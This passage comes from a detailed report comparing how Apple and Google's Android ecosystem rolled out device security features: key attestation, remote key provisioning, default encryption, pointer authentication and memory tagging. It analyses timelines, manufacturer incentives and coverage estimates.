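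Apple is thus the endorser, but it also takes part in every new attestation and could refuse to issue one. Apple warns that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". One hacked but genuine iPhone could obtain valid attestations and pass them to altered copies of the app on other devices. As a partial remedy, Apple provides an approximate count of the keys an app has attested on one device in the past 30 days, which a server can use to spot a phone that is supplying many others. Apple advises against blocking customers based on that count alone, because reinstalling the app also creates a new key.

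App Attest came to the Mac even later, with macOS 27, which Apple presented in June 2026, about a decade after the first Mac with an enclave. Part of the difficulty may be that Mac owners can turn off some of the system's protections. On Macs, App Attest creates keys under a policy that requires those protections to be on, and the attestation reveals the policy, so a server can reject a machine without it. Whatever the reason, Apple's control of the whole product did not bring this feature to the Mac quickly.

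### One design, one set of flaws

Apple's small product range helped it deploy the enclave, but it also means that a single mistake affects many people. Every iPhone with the same chip has the same enclave circuits and boot ROM. Apple sold the A7 in the iPhone 5s from September 2013 until at least early 2016, so a serious flaw in that chip's boot ROM would have affected every iPhone 5s made over more than two years. If Apple had reused the faulty code in the next chip, the flaw would have affected that generation too.

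The severity of a Secure Enclave flaw depends on where it lies. Because Apple controls the update channel, it can send a fix for the enclave's operating system to all supported phones on the same day. A flaw in the boot ROM stays in every phone already sold, and Apple can correct it only in later chips.

With the A13, Apple added a monitor that makes its own record of the software the enclave starts. The enclave ties its most sensitive keys to that record. This is meant to keep the keys tied to the right software even if somebody finds a vulnerability in the enclave's boot ROM. Phones with earlier chips do not have the monitor.

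## Android's hardware-backed keys and attestation: the documented rollout

Google made attestation compulsory on new Android phones in August 2017, three years before Apple gave other companies a general way to check iPhones. Other manufacturers made most of those Android phones, but they had to follow Google's rules if they wanted its apps. The rules covered only new models, so attestation could spread no faster than owners replaced their phones.

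### Who has to act

Key attestation on an Android phone depends on four parties. The chip designer builds an isolated mode into the main processor, and the TEE supplier writes the small operating system that runs there. The phone maker combines the two and, under the original scheme, also loads a secret attestation key in the factory. Google defines how Android communicates with the isolated mode, issues the attestation keys, and vouches for them with its root certificate.

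One company can fill several of these roles. Google gives phone makers Trusty, its own TEE operating system, for free, while other TEE systems can be costly, according to XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*. A phone maker can therefore use Trusty to avoid paying a TEE supplier, but it still has to make Trusty work on the chip it has bought.

Google's interface between Android and a phone's trusted execution environment (TEE), originally called Keymaster and now KeyMint, only passes requests into the TEE, where the supplier's own software handles the keys. Android Open Source Project documentation describes Keymaster 1 as "completely incompatible" with earlier versions such as Keymaster 0. Apps could not use the new features on a phone until someone had written matching software for that phone's TEE. At Apple, the same change would involve only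 Apple's own teams.

### Rules, tests and certification

Google's main tool is the Compatibility Definition Document (CDD), which lists the requirements a device must meet to count as Android-compatible. Google publishes an edition for each version of Android, and the current one covers Android 17. The CDD uses terms such as "MUST" and "STRONGLY RECOMMENDED" as defined in an internet standard. Google has used "STRONGLY RECOMMENDED" to warn manufacturers of a requirement it intends to impose later.

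Phone makers must also pass two sets of tests. The Compatibility Test Suite (CTS) runs automatically on the phone with its final software, and makers must use the latest version available when they finish that software. A person runs the second set, the CTS Verifier, to check parts that a program cannot judge, such as the camera. Google acknowledges in the Android Open Source Project's edition for Android 6.0 that no set of tests is fully comprehensive.

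Android's source code is open, so a manufacturer can build a phone without following any of these rules. But it needs Google's approval to include Google's apps, among them the Play Store, where most owners get their other apps. Android Authority, reporting on the Android 6.0 rules, wrote that manufacturers who altered a power-saving feature against the rules would lose Google's certification for the product. Losing certification is a severe penalty in markets where buyers expect the Play Store, so Google can set requirements for companies it does not own.

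The penalty works only if Google can detect violations. Google forbids manufacturers from leaving attestation keys unencrypted on the phones they sell, but A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that automated checks for this are generally impractical. Google relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. Apple doesn't have this problem with its own phones, although it still has to supervise the contractors that assemble them.

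Phones without Google's apps are outside this system. According to Android Developers, their makers may create their own root certificates and decide what their attestations mean, though Google knows of none that has. A bank that trusts only Google's root cannot verify these phones.

### From optional to compulsory, 2012 to 2017

Android's key store began as software. According to *Keystore Key Attestation* (Willden, 2017), it encrypted keys with the owner's passcode in Android 4.0, released in 2011, and Android 4.1 added support for secure hardware in 2012. Willden, a Google engineer, wrote that secure hardware was already widespread before Google required it. This hardware was usually a trusted execution environment (TEE) and only sometimes a separate chip.

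Android 6.0, released in October 2015, let apps restrict what each key could do. An app could create a key that could only sign, or one that worked only after the owner had scanned a fingerprint, and the secure hardware would refuse any other use.

In the CDD for Android 6.0, Google strongly recommended secure hardware but did not yet require it on most phones. It warned that it planned to make the hardware compulsory in the next version. Google did require it on phones with a fingerprint reader that other developers' apps could use, so secure hardware came with the fingerprint reader, as on the iPhone. 9to5Google quotes the rule that these phones "MUST have a hardware-backed keystore implementation" and must match fingerprints in a TEE or on a chip with a secure connection to one.

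Android 7.0 introduced the general requirement in August 2016, about ten months after the warning. New phones with a secure lock screen, such as a PIN or pattern, had to have secure hardware that stored keys and checked the lock-screen code. Manufacturers could use Trusty, another system based on the isolated mode of Arm processors, or an independently reviewed alternative.

Android 7.0 also introduced key attestation as an option. Google's *Android Keystore Attestation* (2016), a set of training slides dated 21 January, lists attestation and CDD requirements on its agenda, so work was already well advanced seven months before the release. Google made attestation compulsory for new phones that shipped with the Play Store with Android 8.0 in August 2017, 19 months after the slides. The full lead time is longer, since Google must have begun the design before it made the slides.

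Google's SafetyNet service, which told apps whether a phone was genuine and running known software, used key attestation internally, according to Willden. Google was therefore one of the first relying parties, much as Apple was for the Secure Enclave, and it benefited directly when more manufacturers supported the feature.

This table shows Google's minimum requirements for new phones, by the Android version they launched with. Many phones exceeded these requirements.

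| Android version at launch | Secure hardware | Key attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0, no fingerprint reader | Recommended | Not yet available |
| 6.0, fingerprint reader open to apps | Required | Not yet available |
| 7.0, secure lock screen | Required | Optional |
| 8.0 or later, secure lock screen and Play Store | Required | Required |

### Why coverage follows phone replacement

Google's exemption for older models let a phone that launched with Android 6.0 and no fingerprint reader upgrade to 8.0 even if it lacked secure hardware. The Android 8.0 Compatibility Definition Document exempts older phones only from the requirement for a hardware-backed key store, while the Android 9 edition also exempts them from key attestation. Google may have only been clarifying its wording, since a phone without secure hardware could not have produced a trustworthy attestation.

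There are two technical reasons for the exemption. The first is that a manufacturer may have sold a phone without a trusted operating system in its isolated mode. Google acknowledged in the Android 6.0 edition that an update might not be able to fix this. Google made similar exceptions for encryption and for verified boot, in which each stage of the software checks the next as the phone starts. Its general practice was not to require manufacturers to rebuild phones they had already sold.

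The second reason is specific to attestation. Under the original scheme, the manufacturer had to load a secret attestation key into each phone in the factory. If Google had tried to send these keys to older phones over the internet, its server would have had to distinguish genuine phones from computers imitating them, which is the problem attestation was meant to solve. A phone that left the factory without a secret Google recognises cannot prove that it is genuine.

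Attestation therefore spread as people bought new phones. A rough estimate of the delay uses the steady sales and four-year phone lifespan assumed earlier. Because not every phone sold in August 2017 was a new model, the estimate also assumes that the share of sales made up of phones launched with Android 8.0 or later rose evenly from zero to 100% over two years.

| Time since August 2017 | Share of phones in use that had to support attestation |
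|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% |
| 2 years | 25% |
| 3 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 75% |
| 6 years | 100% |

The first two years of sales add one year's worth of phones with attestation, and each later year adds a full year's worth. The phones in use equal four years of sales, so the share with attestation reaches half in August 2020. That date would be six months earlier if phones lasted three years and six months later if they lasted five. Real coverage was higher at first because some makers supported attestation before they had to.

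A bank that counted phones by their current version of Android would overestimate the share guaranteed to support attestation. In the example, a quarter of phones in use after two years had launched with Android 8.0 or later. If manufacturers had also updated a third of the older phones to 8.0, half of all phones would be running 8.0 or later, twice the guaranteed share.

Google could have shortened the wait by requiring attestation earlier, but not by sending updates faster. The same is true of many security features that depend on a secret installed during manufacturing.

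### The separate security chip

Google's rules made the TEE universal on new phones but let each manufacturer decide whether to include StrongBox, the secure-element option that Google first shipped in the Pixel 3 in 2018. In 2022, when Android 12 was current, XDA Developers reported that the CDD strongly recommended StrongBox but few phones had it, and that it would probably become a requirement in a later release.

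Google's white paper *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (August 2026) describes the TEE as "globally available" on Android and notes that standard devices typically keep their keys there. It presents StrongBox as the option for government identity documents and other uses that need the highest security. Eight years after the Pixel 3, a bank still could not assume that an Android phone had the separate chip.

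Manufacturers can choose whether to include StrongBox, but if they do, Google's CDD requires it to be certified against recognised standards for secure chips or evaluated by an accredited laboratory that assumes a highly capable attacker. A bank that accepts only StrongBox keys therefore knows what minimum level of security to expect, but the requirement also makes StrongBox more expensive to offer.

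Google turned its recommendation for the TEE into a requirement within a year but left StrongBox as a recommendation for much longer. It has not published its reasoning, but the likely reason is cost. Most phones already had a processor with an isolated mode, so meeting the TEE requirement mainly took software and testing. StrongBox needs secure hardware that many processors lack, and a manufacturer would have to buy it for every phone. The added cost matters most for cheap phones, whose makers Google needs to keep on Android.

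### One key for 100,000 phones

A phone with its own permanent attestation key would show the same key to every app, and companies could use it to track the owner. To prevent this, Google required manufacturers to share each key among many phones. As one way to comply, the CDD suggests using a single key for a model's first 100,000 units, after which the manufacturer may use a different key for each further 100,000. A production run of five million could therefore have up to 50 keys.

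Sharing an attestation key among phones protects privacy but makes a leak much more damaging. Tens of thousands of honest owners' phones hold the same key, and a server cannot distinguish their attestations from an attacker's. Google can leave the key valid, which lets the attacker make any computer pass as a secure phone, or revoke it, which makes the honest owners' phones fail the check too.

The size of the group also affects how likely an owner is to be caught up in a leak. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an attacker extracts the key from any particular phone. With individual keys, an owner faces a one-in-a-million risk. If 100,000 phones share a key, the owner is affected when an attacker succeeds against any of them, and the probability is

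1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and a careless factory may be a greater danger than attacks on individual phones. But the design was fragile because a tiny risk per phone adds up to a substantial risk for everyone in the group.

XDA Developers warned that owners of phones with revoked keys could lose access to services such as Google Pay, and that only a repair by the manufacturer would restore it. Google considers the number of affected phones when deciding how quickly to revoke a key, and it usually waits if it can safely give the phones new keys. An attacker may therefore be able to use a key from a popular model for longer.

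Google also had to rebuild its revocation system. Early certificates contained the address of a list of revoked certificates, but Google found this too inflexible. In September 2019, three years after Android began offering attestation, Google replaced it with a single online list. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019), written by two members of Google's Android security team, explains that the new list separates permanent revocation from temporary suspension and gives a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw.

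Some keys have leaked. Google finds them by analysing attestations in use, through reports from researchers, and on social media, where people have posted them. A-SIT Plus explains that many attackers can copy one leaked key file onto other devices and use it to produce attestations that look valid until Google revokes the key.

### Remote provisioning

Google's solution was to stop sending secret keys to factories. Under remote key provisioning, a phone creates its own keys and collects certificates for them over the internet. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, a post by a Google engineer, describes the process:

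1. The phone generates a key pair from a secret unique to that phone. The private key stays in the secure hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates a supply of attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs this request with the private key it created in the factory.
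3. Google's server checks the signature against the uploaded public key. If it matches, the server returns certificates that generally last up to two months.
4. The phone stores the certificates and uses a different attestation key for each app.
5. The phone repeats the request when its certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Nobody in the factory handles a private key, so nobody there can leak one. If an attacker breaks into one phone's secure hardware, Google can revoke that phone's keys without affecting other owners. Google can also refuse new certificates to phones running software with a known flaw, then resume issuing them once the phones have a fix. Previously, a phone whose factory key was revoked usually lost the ability to attest permanently.

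Shared keys were meant to prevent tracking. To keep individual keys from bringing it back, Google rotates them, gives each app a different one, and divides the work between servers. The server that verifies the phone's identity does not see the attestation keys. According to Bires, this means Google cannot link an attestation key to the phone that requested it. Owners have to trust that Google runs its servers as described.

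The manufacturer still has an essential role, because Google trusts whatever public keys the manufacturer uploads. A dishonest employee could upload a public key whose private half was on an ordinary computer, and Google would then certify that computer as a phone. The Android Open Source Project's design document, *Remote Provisioning HAL*, sets out three phases that strengthen this step. In the first, a key in the TEE signs the certificate requests. In the second, the signing keys derive from a hardware secret that only the earliest startup code can read. In the third, the chip designer also registers or certifies each public key, so fraud at the phone factory alone would no longer be enough to get a fake device certified.

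Google also lets manufacturers certify the public keys themselves instead of uploading each one. Manufacturers that do this must pass an audit of their factory's physical security, their systems for protecting keys and their plans for handling a breach. Google recommends uploading the keys because it is cheaper and has fewer disadvantages.

Remote provisioning became mandatory later than planned. Android 12 introduced it as an option in October 2021, and Bires announced in March 2022 that Android 13, which came out that August, would make it compulsory. But according to Android Developers, support was still optional under the policy for Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16, released in June 2025, must use it exclusively. A-SIT Plus instead dates the requirement to Android 15.

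These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Part of the disagreement would make sense if Google at one point required phones to include remote provisioning but let them keep factory keys as a fallback, as it may have done. For the end of factory keys in new phones, 2025 is the safer date, because Android Developers, Google's current guide, states what happened, while Bires described a plan. That is almost three years after the date Google first announced and nearly four after remote provisioning became available.

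The new scheme also became easier to improve in Android 14, when the software that requests certificates became a separate module that can be updated without a new version of the whole system, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning*. The module cannot bring remote provisioning to a phone whose secure hardware doesn't support the scheme.

### The new root certificate of 2026

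In 2026, Google used remote provisioning to replace the root certificate at the top of every attestation, a change Bires had told app makers in 2022 to expect. Phones with remote provisioning began receiving certificates under the new root in February and were to use it exclusively by 10 April. The overlap of just over two months was long enough for certificates issued under the old root to expire, and owners did not have to do anything.

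Phones with factory keys cannot make this change because their certificates were fixed during manufacturing. They continue to use the old root, so banks have to trust both roots until people stop using these phones. A phone sold with factory keys in 2025 could still be in use in 2029 or later.

Relying parties had to do most of the work, because Google could replace the certificates on phones with remote provisioning within weeks but could not update other companies' servers, such as a bank's. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for companies that manage Android devices, lists the affected systems, including software that manages employees' phones and services that check a device before allowing a login. Any of these systems that did not add the new root by 10 April would reject genuine phones with remote provisioning, which the guide describes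 as most modern Android devices.

### What was slow and what was not

The time between Google's first offer of a feature and its requirement for new phones varied widely.

| Feature | Optional from | Required on new phones from | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware for keys | Android 4.1, 2012 | Android 7.0, 2016 | 4 years |
| Key attestation | Android 7.0, 2016 | Android 8.0, 2017 | 1 year |
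| StrongBox | Pixel 3, 2018 | Still only recommended in 2022 | More than 3 years |
| Remote provisioning only | Android 12, 2021 | Android 16, 2025 | Almost 4 years |

Attestation rolled out fastest because the hardware was already in place. Android 7.0 had just required secure hardware, and Google supplied the keys, so manufacturers mainly had to add software and a step in the factory. Remote provisioning needed new software in the secure hardware, a new factory process and a connection to Google's servers. StrongBox needed hardware that many phones did not have. This fits the theory that delays grow with the number of companies that have to change something, although four features are too few to separate that effect from the effect of cost.

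Google could set deadlines but still had to wait for manufacturers. It gave them notice, exempted their existing phones and let the date for remote provisioning slip, as a platform owner that needs its manufacturers' cooperation has reason to do. Even so, a requirement in the CDD applied to every company that wanted the Play Store, which no voluntary agreement among phone makers could have guaranteed.

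How Android compares with Apple depends on the feature. For secure key storage, Apple removed the last iPhone without a Secure Enclave from its main range in September 2015, and Google required secure hardware on new models 11 months later. The actual gap was longer, because Android phone makers could keep selling older models without secure hardware, whereas Apple had already dropped such phones from its main range. Google's requirement was also weaker, since a TEE was enough to meet it.

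Google made attestation available four years before Apple released App Attest, and required it three years before. But App Attest came in a software update, and every iPhone that could run the update already had an enclave, so Apple could offer the feature on most iPhones in use within months. By the rough estimate above, Google's requirement had reached only about half of Android phones by then. A bank that wanted to check all its customers' phones could have checked a larger share of Android phones than iPhones in 2018, but a larger share of iPhones soon after 2020.

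## Matched comparisons: security features that both Apple and Android adopted

Apple and Google solved similar problems with different designs, so part of the gap between the rollouts of the Secure Enclave and Android's hardware-backed keys comes from what each company chose to build. A separate processor like the Secure Enclave costs more than an isolated mode of an existing one. A fairer test compares how long each ecosystem took to spread a feature that both adopted from the same starting point.

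Storage encryption, pointer authentication and memory tagging come close to a matched comparison. Apple and Google promised default encryption in the same month. Pointer authentication and memory tagging come from Arm, which defines the processor architecture used in both iPhones and Android phones and offers it to every licensee. Neither side had to invent the feature, so differences in timing are better evidence of who had to act and who wanted to.

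### Default encryption, 2014 to 2016

A phone with encrypted storage keeps its files scrambled, and reading them takes a key that the owner's passcode unlocks. In September 2014 Apple announced that iOS 8 would encrypt files automatically so that only the owner could unlock them, according to The Register's *Google's 'encrypted-by-default' Android is NOT encrypting by default* (2015). On 18 September The Washington Post reported that Google would encrypt by default too. The Encryption Compendium, a catalogue of writings on encryption, summarises the Post article as saying that Android already offered encryption in its settings but few people knew how to turn it on, and that Google wanted to compete with the iPhone.

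Google said that every device launching with Android 5.0 would encrypt its storage out of the box. Its own Nexus 6 phone and Nexus 9 tablet did. But AppleInsider reported that when other makers showed their Android 5.0 phones in early 2015, neither Samsung's expensive Galaxy S6 nor Motorola's cheap Moto E encrypted all its storage automatically. Google admitted in a statement quoted by Sophos (2015) that it had not reached its goal "due to performance issues on some Android partner devices".

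Encryption slowed some phones. Suppose a phone can read 200 megabytes a second from storage but can decrypt only 50. An app that loads 100 megabytes then takes two seconds to open instead of half a second. Every iPhone that could run iOS 8 already had a separate encryption engine, which avoids this slowdown.

Google restored the encryption requirement with Android 6.0 in October 2015, but only for some phones, according to Slashdot's *Google Makes Full-Disk Encryption Mandatory For Some Android 6.0 Devices*. A Google spokesman called these "high-performing devices" in a February 2016 CNN Money article that Gruber quotes. At the time, only 1.2% of Android phones ran Android 6.0, and fewer than 35% had prompted their owners to turn on encryption during setup.

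In March 2016 Jack Nicas of The Wall Street Journal reported that 95% of iPhones were encrypted, compared with under 10% of the world's 1.4 billion Android phones. According to a summary of his article, iPhone in Canada's *Google Finding it Difficult to Encrypt Android Smartphones* (2016), some manufacturers resisted encryption because they feared it would slow their phones, and Google did not insist because it feared driving them away from the official version of Android, on which it made the most money. Afonin's *Smartphone Encryption* (2016), a blog post from a company that makes tools for breaking into phones, adds that many of the encrypted Android phones were Nexus models. BGR's *Almost Every iPhone On The Planet Is Encrypted* put the Android figure lower, at 2%.

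A rough calculation suggests that Google's broken promise explained little of the gap by March 2016. Phones that launched with Android 5.0 went on sale from November 2014. Under the assumptions used earlier for attestation, including a four-year lifespan and a two-year changeover to new models, these phones would have accounted for 0.44 years' worth of sales by March 2016, or 11% of the installed base (0.44 / 4). Even if every manufacturer had complied, coverage would have been only slightly above the Journal's estimate. A growing market would raise the figure somewhat.

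Apple reached 95% because its updates protected phones that people already owned. Almost the same share of iPhones, 94%, ran iOS 8 or 9, according to CNN Money. If Apple had protected only the phones it sold from September 2014 onwards, it would have reached about 38% after 18 months (1.5 / 4). Most of Apple's lead comes from its control of updates and the encryption engine it had put into earlier phones.

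Cheap phones remained a problem for years. In February 2019, *The Week in Internet News* (Gross, 2019) relayed a report that Google engineers had developed an encryption method fast enough for cheap and underpowered phones. Later that year, about five years after its original announcement, Google made encryption compulsory for every new phone with the release of Android 10. By 2026, encryption on Android was mandatory and always on (Google, *Android Security Paper*, 2026).

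### Pointer authentication

A running program keeps many addresses in memory, such as the place in the code to return to when it finishes a task. An attacker who finds a bug that lets them overwrite memory can replace one of these addresses and send the processor to code of their choice. Pointer authentication stops this by having the processor sign addresses. The processor computes a short signature from the address, some context and a secret key, and stores it in the otherwise unused top bits of the 64-bit address. It computes the signature again before following the address, and if the two differ, the program normally crashes instead of running the attacker's code.

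Arm added pointer authentication to its architecture in 2016. Apple shipped it two years later in the A12 chip and, according to its *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, was the first company to do so. The feature took about 19 months to become standard across the iPhone range, because Apple kept selling the iPhone 8, which had an older chip, until April 2020. Its replacement, the $399 iPhone SE, had the newer A13 chip, so Apple's cheapest new phone also had pointer authentication.

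The Android dates are harder to establish because phone makers rarely advertise pointer authentication. Google's Pixel 7, released in 2022, used Arm version 8.2 cores, according to PhoneArena's *Pixel 8, Pixel 8 Pro set to be the first phones*. Arm introduced pointer authentication in version 8.3. The Pixel 8 followed in October 2023. Brand (2023), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security research team, published a crash report from his own Pixel 8 that lists four kinds of pointer-authentication key as enabled.

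Google's own phones therefore trailed the iPhone by five years. Other makers may have been somewhat quicker, since from about the start of 2022 they sold phones with Armv9 cores, which build on later revisions of Armv8. Those phones probably had the necessary circuits, but their software may not have used them.

Apple started early, but it acknowledges that its original implementation had a timing flaw. When the processor guessed ahead and checked a signature before it needed to, small differences in how long the check took could let an attacker identify a valid one. Apple used what it learned when designing its next memory protection.

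### Memory tagging

Pointer authentication protects addresses after a memory error has occurred, while memory tagging is meant to catch the error itself. The two most important kinds of error are writing past the end of a block of memory the program has been given and using a block after releasing it. Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) cites Google data showing that memory errors once made up about 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Apple reports that the known attack chains that commercial spyware uses against iPhones also depend on memory errors.

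Memory tagging works like a cloakroom that will hand over a coat only to somebody with the matching ticket:

1. When a program asks for a block of memory, the system chooses one of 16 possible tags. It attaches the tag to the block and to the address it gives the program.
2. Each time the program uses the address, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, the program crashes.
3. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so a write that runs over the end of one block fails.
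4. When the program hands a block back, the system changes its tag, so the old address stops working.

The hardware stores a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes of memory, an overhead of 1/32, or about 3%. An attacker who guesses a tag at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and a 1 in 256 chance of guessing two independent tags. A wrong guess crashes the program. The protection is strong only while the tags stay secret. It also depends on the processor's mode. Synchronous mode stops a bad access immediately, while asynchronous mode reports the error slightly later, which gives an attacker a short time to act.

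Beebom says Arm introduced memory tagging in 2018, while Apple says the specification was published in 2019. Google (2023) says it had worked on the technology with Arm, chip designers and phone makers since 2018, so neither Apple nor Google could have been surprised by it.

Android supported memory tagging well before any phone did. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android 12, released in 2021, could tag memory in the kernel (the core of the operating system) and in apps. The Pixel 7's cores were too old to support the feature, which reached buyers only with the Pixel 8 in October 2023. Arm's *Enabling MTE on Pixel 8* calls the Pixel 8 the first smartphone to support tagging out of the box.

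Memory tagging was available as a setting for app developers. After setting aside memory for the tags, Brand used a few commands to turn tagging on for nearly all the software on his phone. He noticed no slowdown, and the apps he used every day kept working, which surprised him. Within the first weeks, tagging caught a real bug in an app on a colleague's phone. But Brand could not protect the software for Bluetooth, contactless payments and the secure element, or a central system process, because Google had locked tagging off for them.

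GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, began using tagging throughout its operating system on the Pixel 8 in the month the phone went on sale. Google has never turned tagging on by default in its own version. According to GrapheneOS's *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*, Android 16 uses it for a few processes if the owner switches on Advanced Protection Mode, a setting for people at particular risk.

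The most likely reason for Google's caution is compatibility. Tagging crashes programs whose errors previously went unnoticed, and Google would have to deal with complaints about apps that stopped working. Even GrapheneOS leaves tagging off by default for most user-installed apps, although users can turn it on.

Apple's version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, did not ship until September 2025, almost two years after the Pixel 8, but it came switched on in every iPhone 17 model and the iPhone Air. It covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, always in synchronous mode. Third-party apps get the protection only if their developers opt in, as on Android.

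Apple says it waited because it judged Arm's original design too weak to stop attacks. It worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022. The original did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could use an error in tagged memory to reach it. The enhanced version checks this access. Apple also designed its processor so that tags could not influence speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions it predicts it will need. Researchers had shown that they could use speculative execution to bypass tagging on Google's Pixels.

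Apple's work on the software and the chip overlapped. In iOS 15 and iOS 17, Apple had already changed how its software arranges memory to keep blocks of different types apart. Its engineers then used tags only for small blocks that this method could not separate. Because they knew which blocks the software would tag, they could estimate how many checks the processor would have to make and design the A19 chip to handle them. The chip design also helped them find further savings in the software. Starting in 2020, Apple's own attack team tested the plans, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototypes.

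All this comes from Apple, which found the feature effective in its own tests. GrapheneOS competes with Apple for security-minded customers but still judged the implementation very good. However, its developers regard the feature as a high-quality version of Arm's memory tagging rather than something new.

The hardware dependence limits Apple too. Heise notes that the protection works only on phones with the A19 or A19 Pro chip, so Apple cannot bring it to an iPhone 16 with an update. But Apple designed the software side partly to give older iPhones as much protection as possible.

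### How a feature can go backwards

In August 2026 Google released the Pixel 11, and memory tagging did not work on it. *There's no GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 phones* (Simons, 2026) reported that the GrapheneOS team could not finish its Pixel 11 version without tagging, might skip the phone, and suspected Google of removing the hardware to save money. Within days the team corrected itself after finding that the chip did have basic tagging hardware, but the phone's firmware had turned it off. According to Privacy Guides, GrapheneOS then guessed that Google had cut the circuits that make tagging fast, and disabled the feature because it had become too slow. Google did not respond to the team's questions, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

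Google turned tagging back on in a December update, less than four months after launch, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*. Few owners would have noticed either change, since Android uses tagging only in part and only under Advanced Protection Mode. It is unclear whether the complaints influenced Google or whether it had always planned to restore the feature.

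The episode suggests that control over a product does not always make its security improve steadily. Google chooses the Pixel's chip design, writes its operating system and sends its updates. That control let Google ship a phone without tagging and then quickly restore the feature.

### The dates side by side

| Feature and common start | Phones | First product | Standard on new phones | Coverage |
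|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default encryption: both companies' announcements, September 2014 | iPhone | iOS 8, September 2014 | September 2014 | About 95%, March 2016 |
| | Android | Nexus 6 and Nexus 9, late 2014 | Fast phones from October 2015, all from 2019 | Under 10%, March 2016 |
| Pointer authentication: Arm, 2016 | iPhone | A12 phones, September 2018 | April 2020 | Half by about spring 2021 (estimate) |
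| | Android | Probably 2022; Pixel 8 in October 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memory tagging: Arm, 2018 | iPhone | iPhone 17 range, September 2025 | New models from September 2025, while older ones stayed on sale | About 15%, September 2026 (estimate) |
| | Android | Pixel 8, October 2023, as an option | Not standard by December 2026 | Unknown, but very low for protection in use |

The estimates for iPhones reuse the sales shares and lifespan assumed for the Secure Enclave. For memory tagging, 60% of one year's sales and a four-year lifespan give 0.6 / 4, or 15% of iPhones in use. Although memory tagging was always on in Apple's newest phones, most iPhones in use a year later still lacked it.

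### Could price explain the difference?

Apple sells few cheap phones, and security features are hardest to include at a low price. MIT Technology Review reported that more than 80% of the 3.4 billion smartphones then in use ran Android, many of them low-end models with less built-in protection than an iPhone. It quotes the privacy researcher Chris Soghoian, who calls the result a "digital security divide". Android still allows a wide range of hardware. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules for Android 17 provide for phones with less than 1 GB of memory and for phones that run only 32-bit software, which Apple stopped supporting in 2017.

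Price alone does not explain the gap, because expensive Android phones also lagged behind iPhones. In 2015, the Galaxy S6 shipped without automatic encryption, while much less powerful iPhones had it. In 2026, the Pixel 11 started at $899, according to iFixit's *Google Pixel 11*, but spent its first months with memory tagging disabled.

Price affected encryption less directly. Google writes one set of rules for all manufacturers, so it had to loosen or split any rule that the slowest phones could not meet. In 2015 Google loosened the encryption rule for everybody, so buyers of fast phones also lost the guarantee of encryption. It later set separate rules for fast and slow phones. Apple avoided this problem because it never made a phone as slow as the slowest Android models.

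### Could chip design explain it?

Apple has much of its lead in pointer authentication because it designs its own processor cores, while Google's Tensor chips for the Pixel use Arm's. Apple could put the circuits into the A12 as soon as its engineers had finished them. Google had to wait for Arm to include them in a core, and then for its own chip to use that core.

Treating core design as a confounder would remove part of integration's effect from the comparison, though, because core design is one of the layers Apple controls. It makes more sense to ask which layer mattered for each feature. Encryption needed no new cores. Google's Nexus devices used other companies' chips and still shipped encrypted, so a company that set the rules for both the software and the device could provide encryption without designing the processor.

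Memory tagging offers a closer test, because Qualcomm, which also designs its own cores and supplies chips to many Android makers, added it at almost the same time as Apple. Qualcomm announced the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 in September 2025, the same month the iPhone 17 came out, and GrapheneOS confirms that the chip has memory tagging. An Arm version number does not reliably show whether a chip supports tagging, because some chips with Armv9 cores do not.

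iPhones came with tagging switched on from the first day, but on phones with the new Qualcomm chip, somebody else still had to set aside memory for the tags, enable the feature in the firmware and decide which software would use it. A year later, Privacy Guides still described Pixels as the only Android devices that officially supported tagging. In April 2026 Android Authority found text in a Samsung app that suggested One UI 9, Samsung's next version of Android, would have a switch for tagging, with a warning that it could slow the phone down. Samsung brought One UI 9 to the Galaxy S26 on 16 September. Mint's *Samsung One UI 9 rollout begins* does not list the switch among the new features, though a news summary could easily omit such a technical setting.

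The Pixel is the best available comparison with the iPhone, since one company makes most of the decisions in both cases. Google offered memory tagging before Apple but has been slower to use it. Part of the reason may be that app developers write for all Android phones and have little reason to fix errors that only a few phones would catch. Google would have to deal with those errors on its own phones first, while Apple could expect every future iPhone to have tagging and could give developers a clear reason to prepare. But GrapheneOS applied the feature to nearly the whole operating system with far fewer resources, so Google could have protected its own software without waiting for app developers. How much a company wants a feature seems to matter here, as well as how many layers it controls.

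### How the adoption model fares

The model of independent phone makers predicted that Android would have a first product earlier than Apple but complete its rollout later. The second prediction holds up better. Apple made encryption standard at once, made pointer authentication standard in 19 months, and put tagging into all its new models in one season. Android took five years to make encryption standard. It has had tagging for three years without making it standard, even on Google's own phones.

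The prediction about first products has a mixed record. The Pixel 8 supported memory tagging nearly two years before any iPhone did, as the model predicts. Apple adopted pointer authentication years before Android manufacturers did. The model predicts an early Android product only where one manufacturer can act alone, and no manufacturer that bought Arm's cores could add pointer authentication to them. This case is therefore consistent with the prediction but hardly tests it. For encryption, the Nexus devices and iOS 8 arrived too close together to support or contradict the prediction.

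Memory tagging cannot yet show whether the gap between Apple and Android widens when more layers have to change, because Android has no date for making tagging standard. It does show that having to change many layers slows an integrated company too. Apple shipped pointer authentication two years after Arm specified it and memory tagging seven years after, although it chose to wait for a stronger version of memory tagging.

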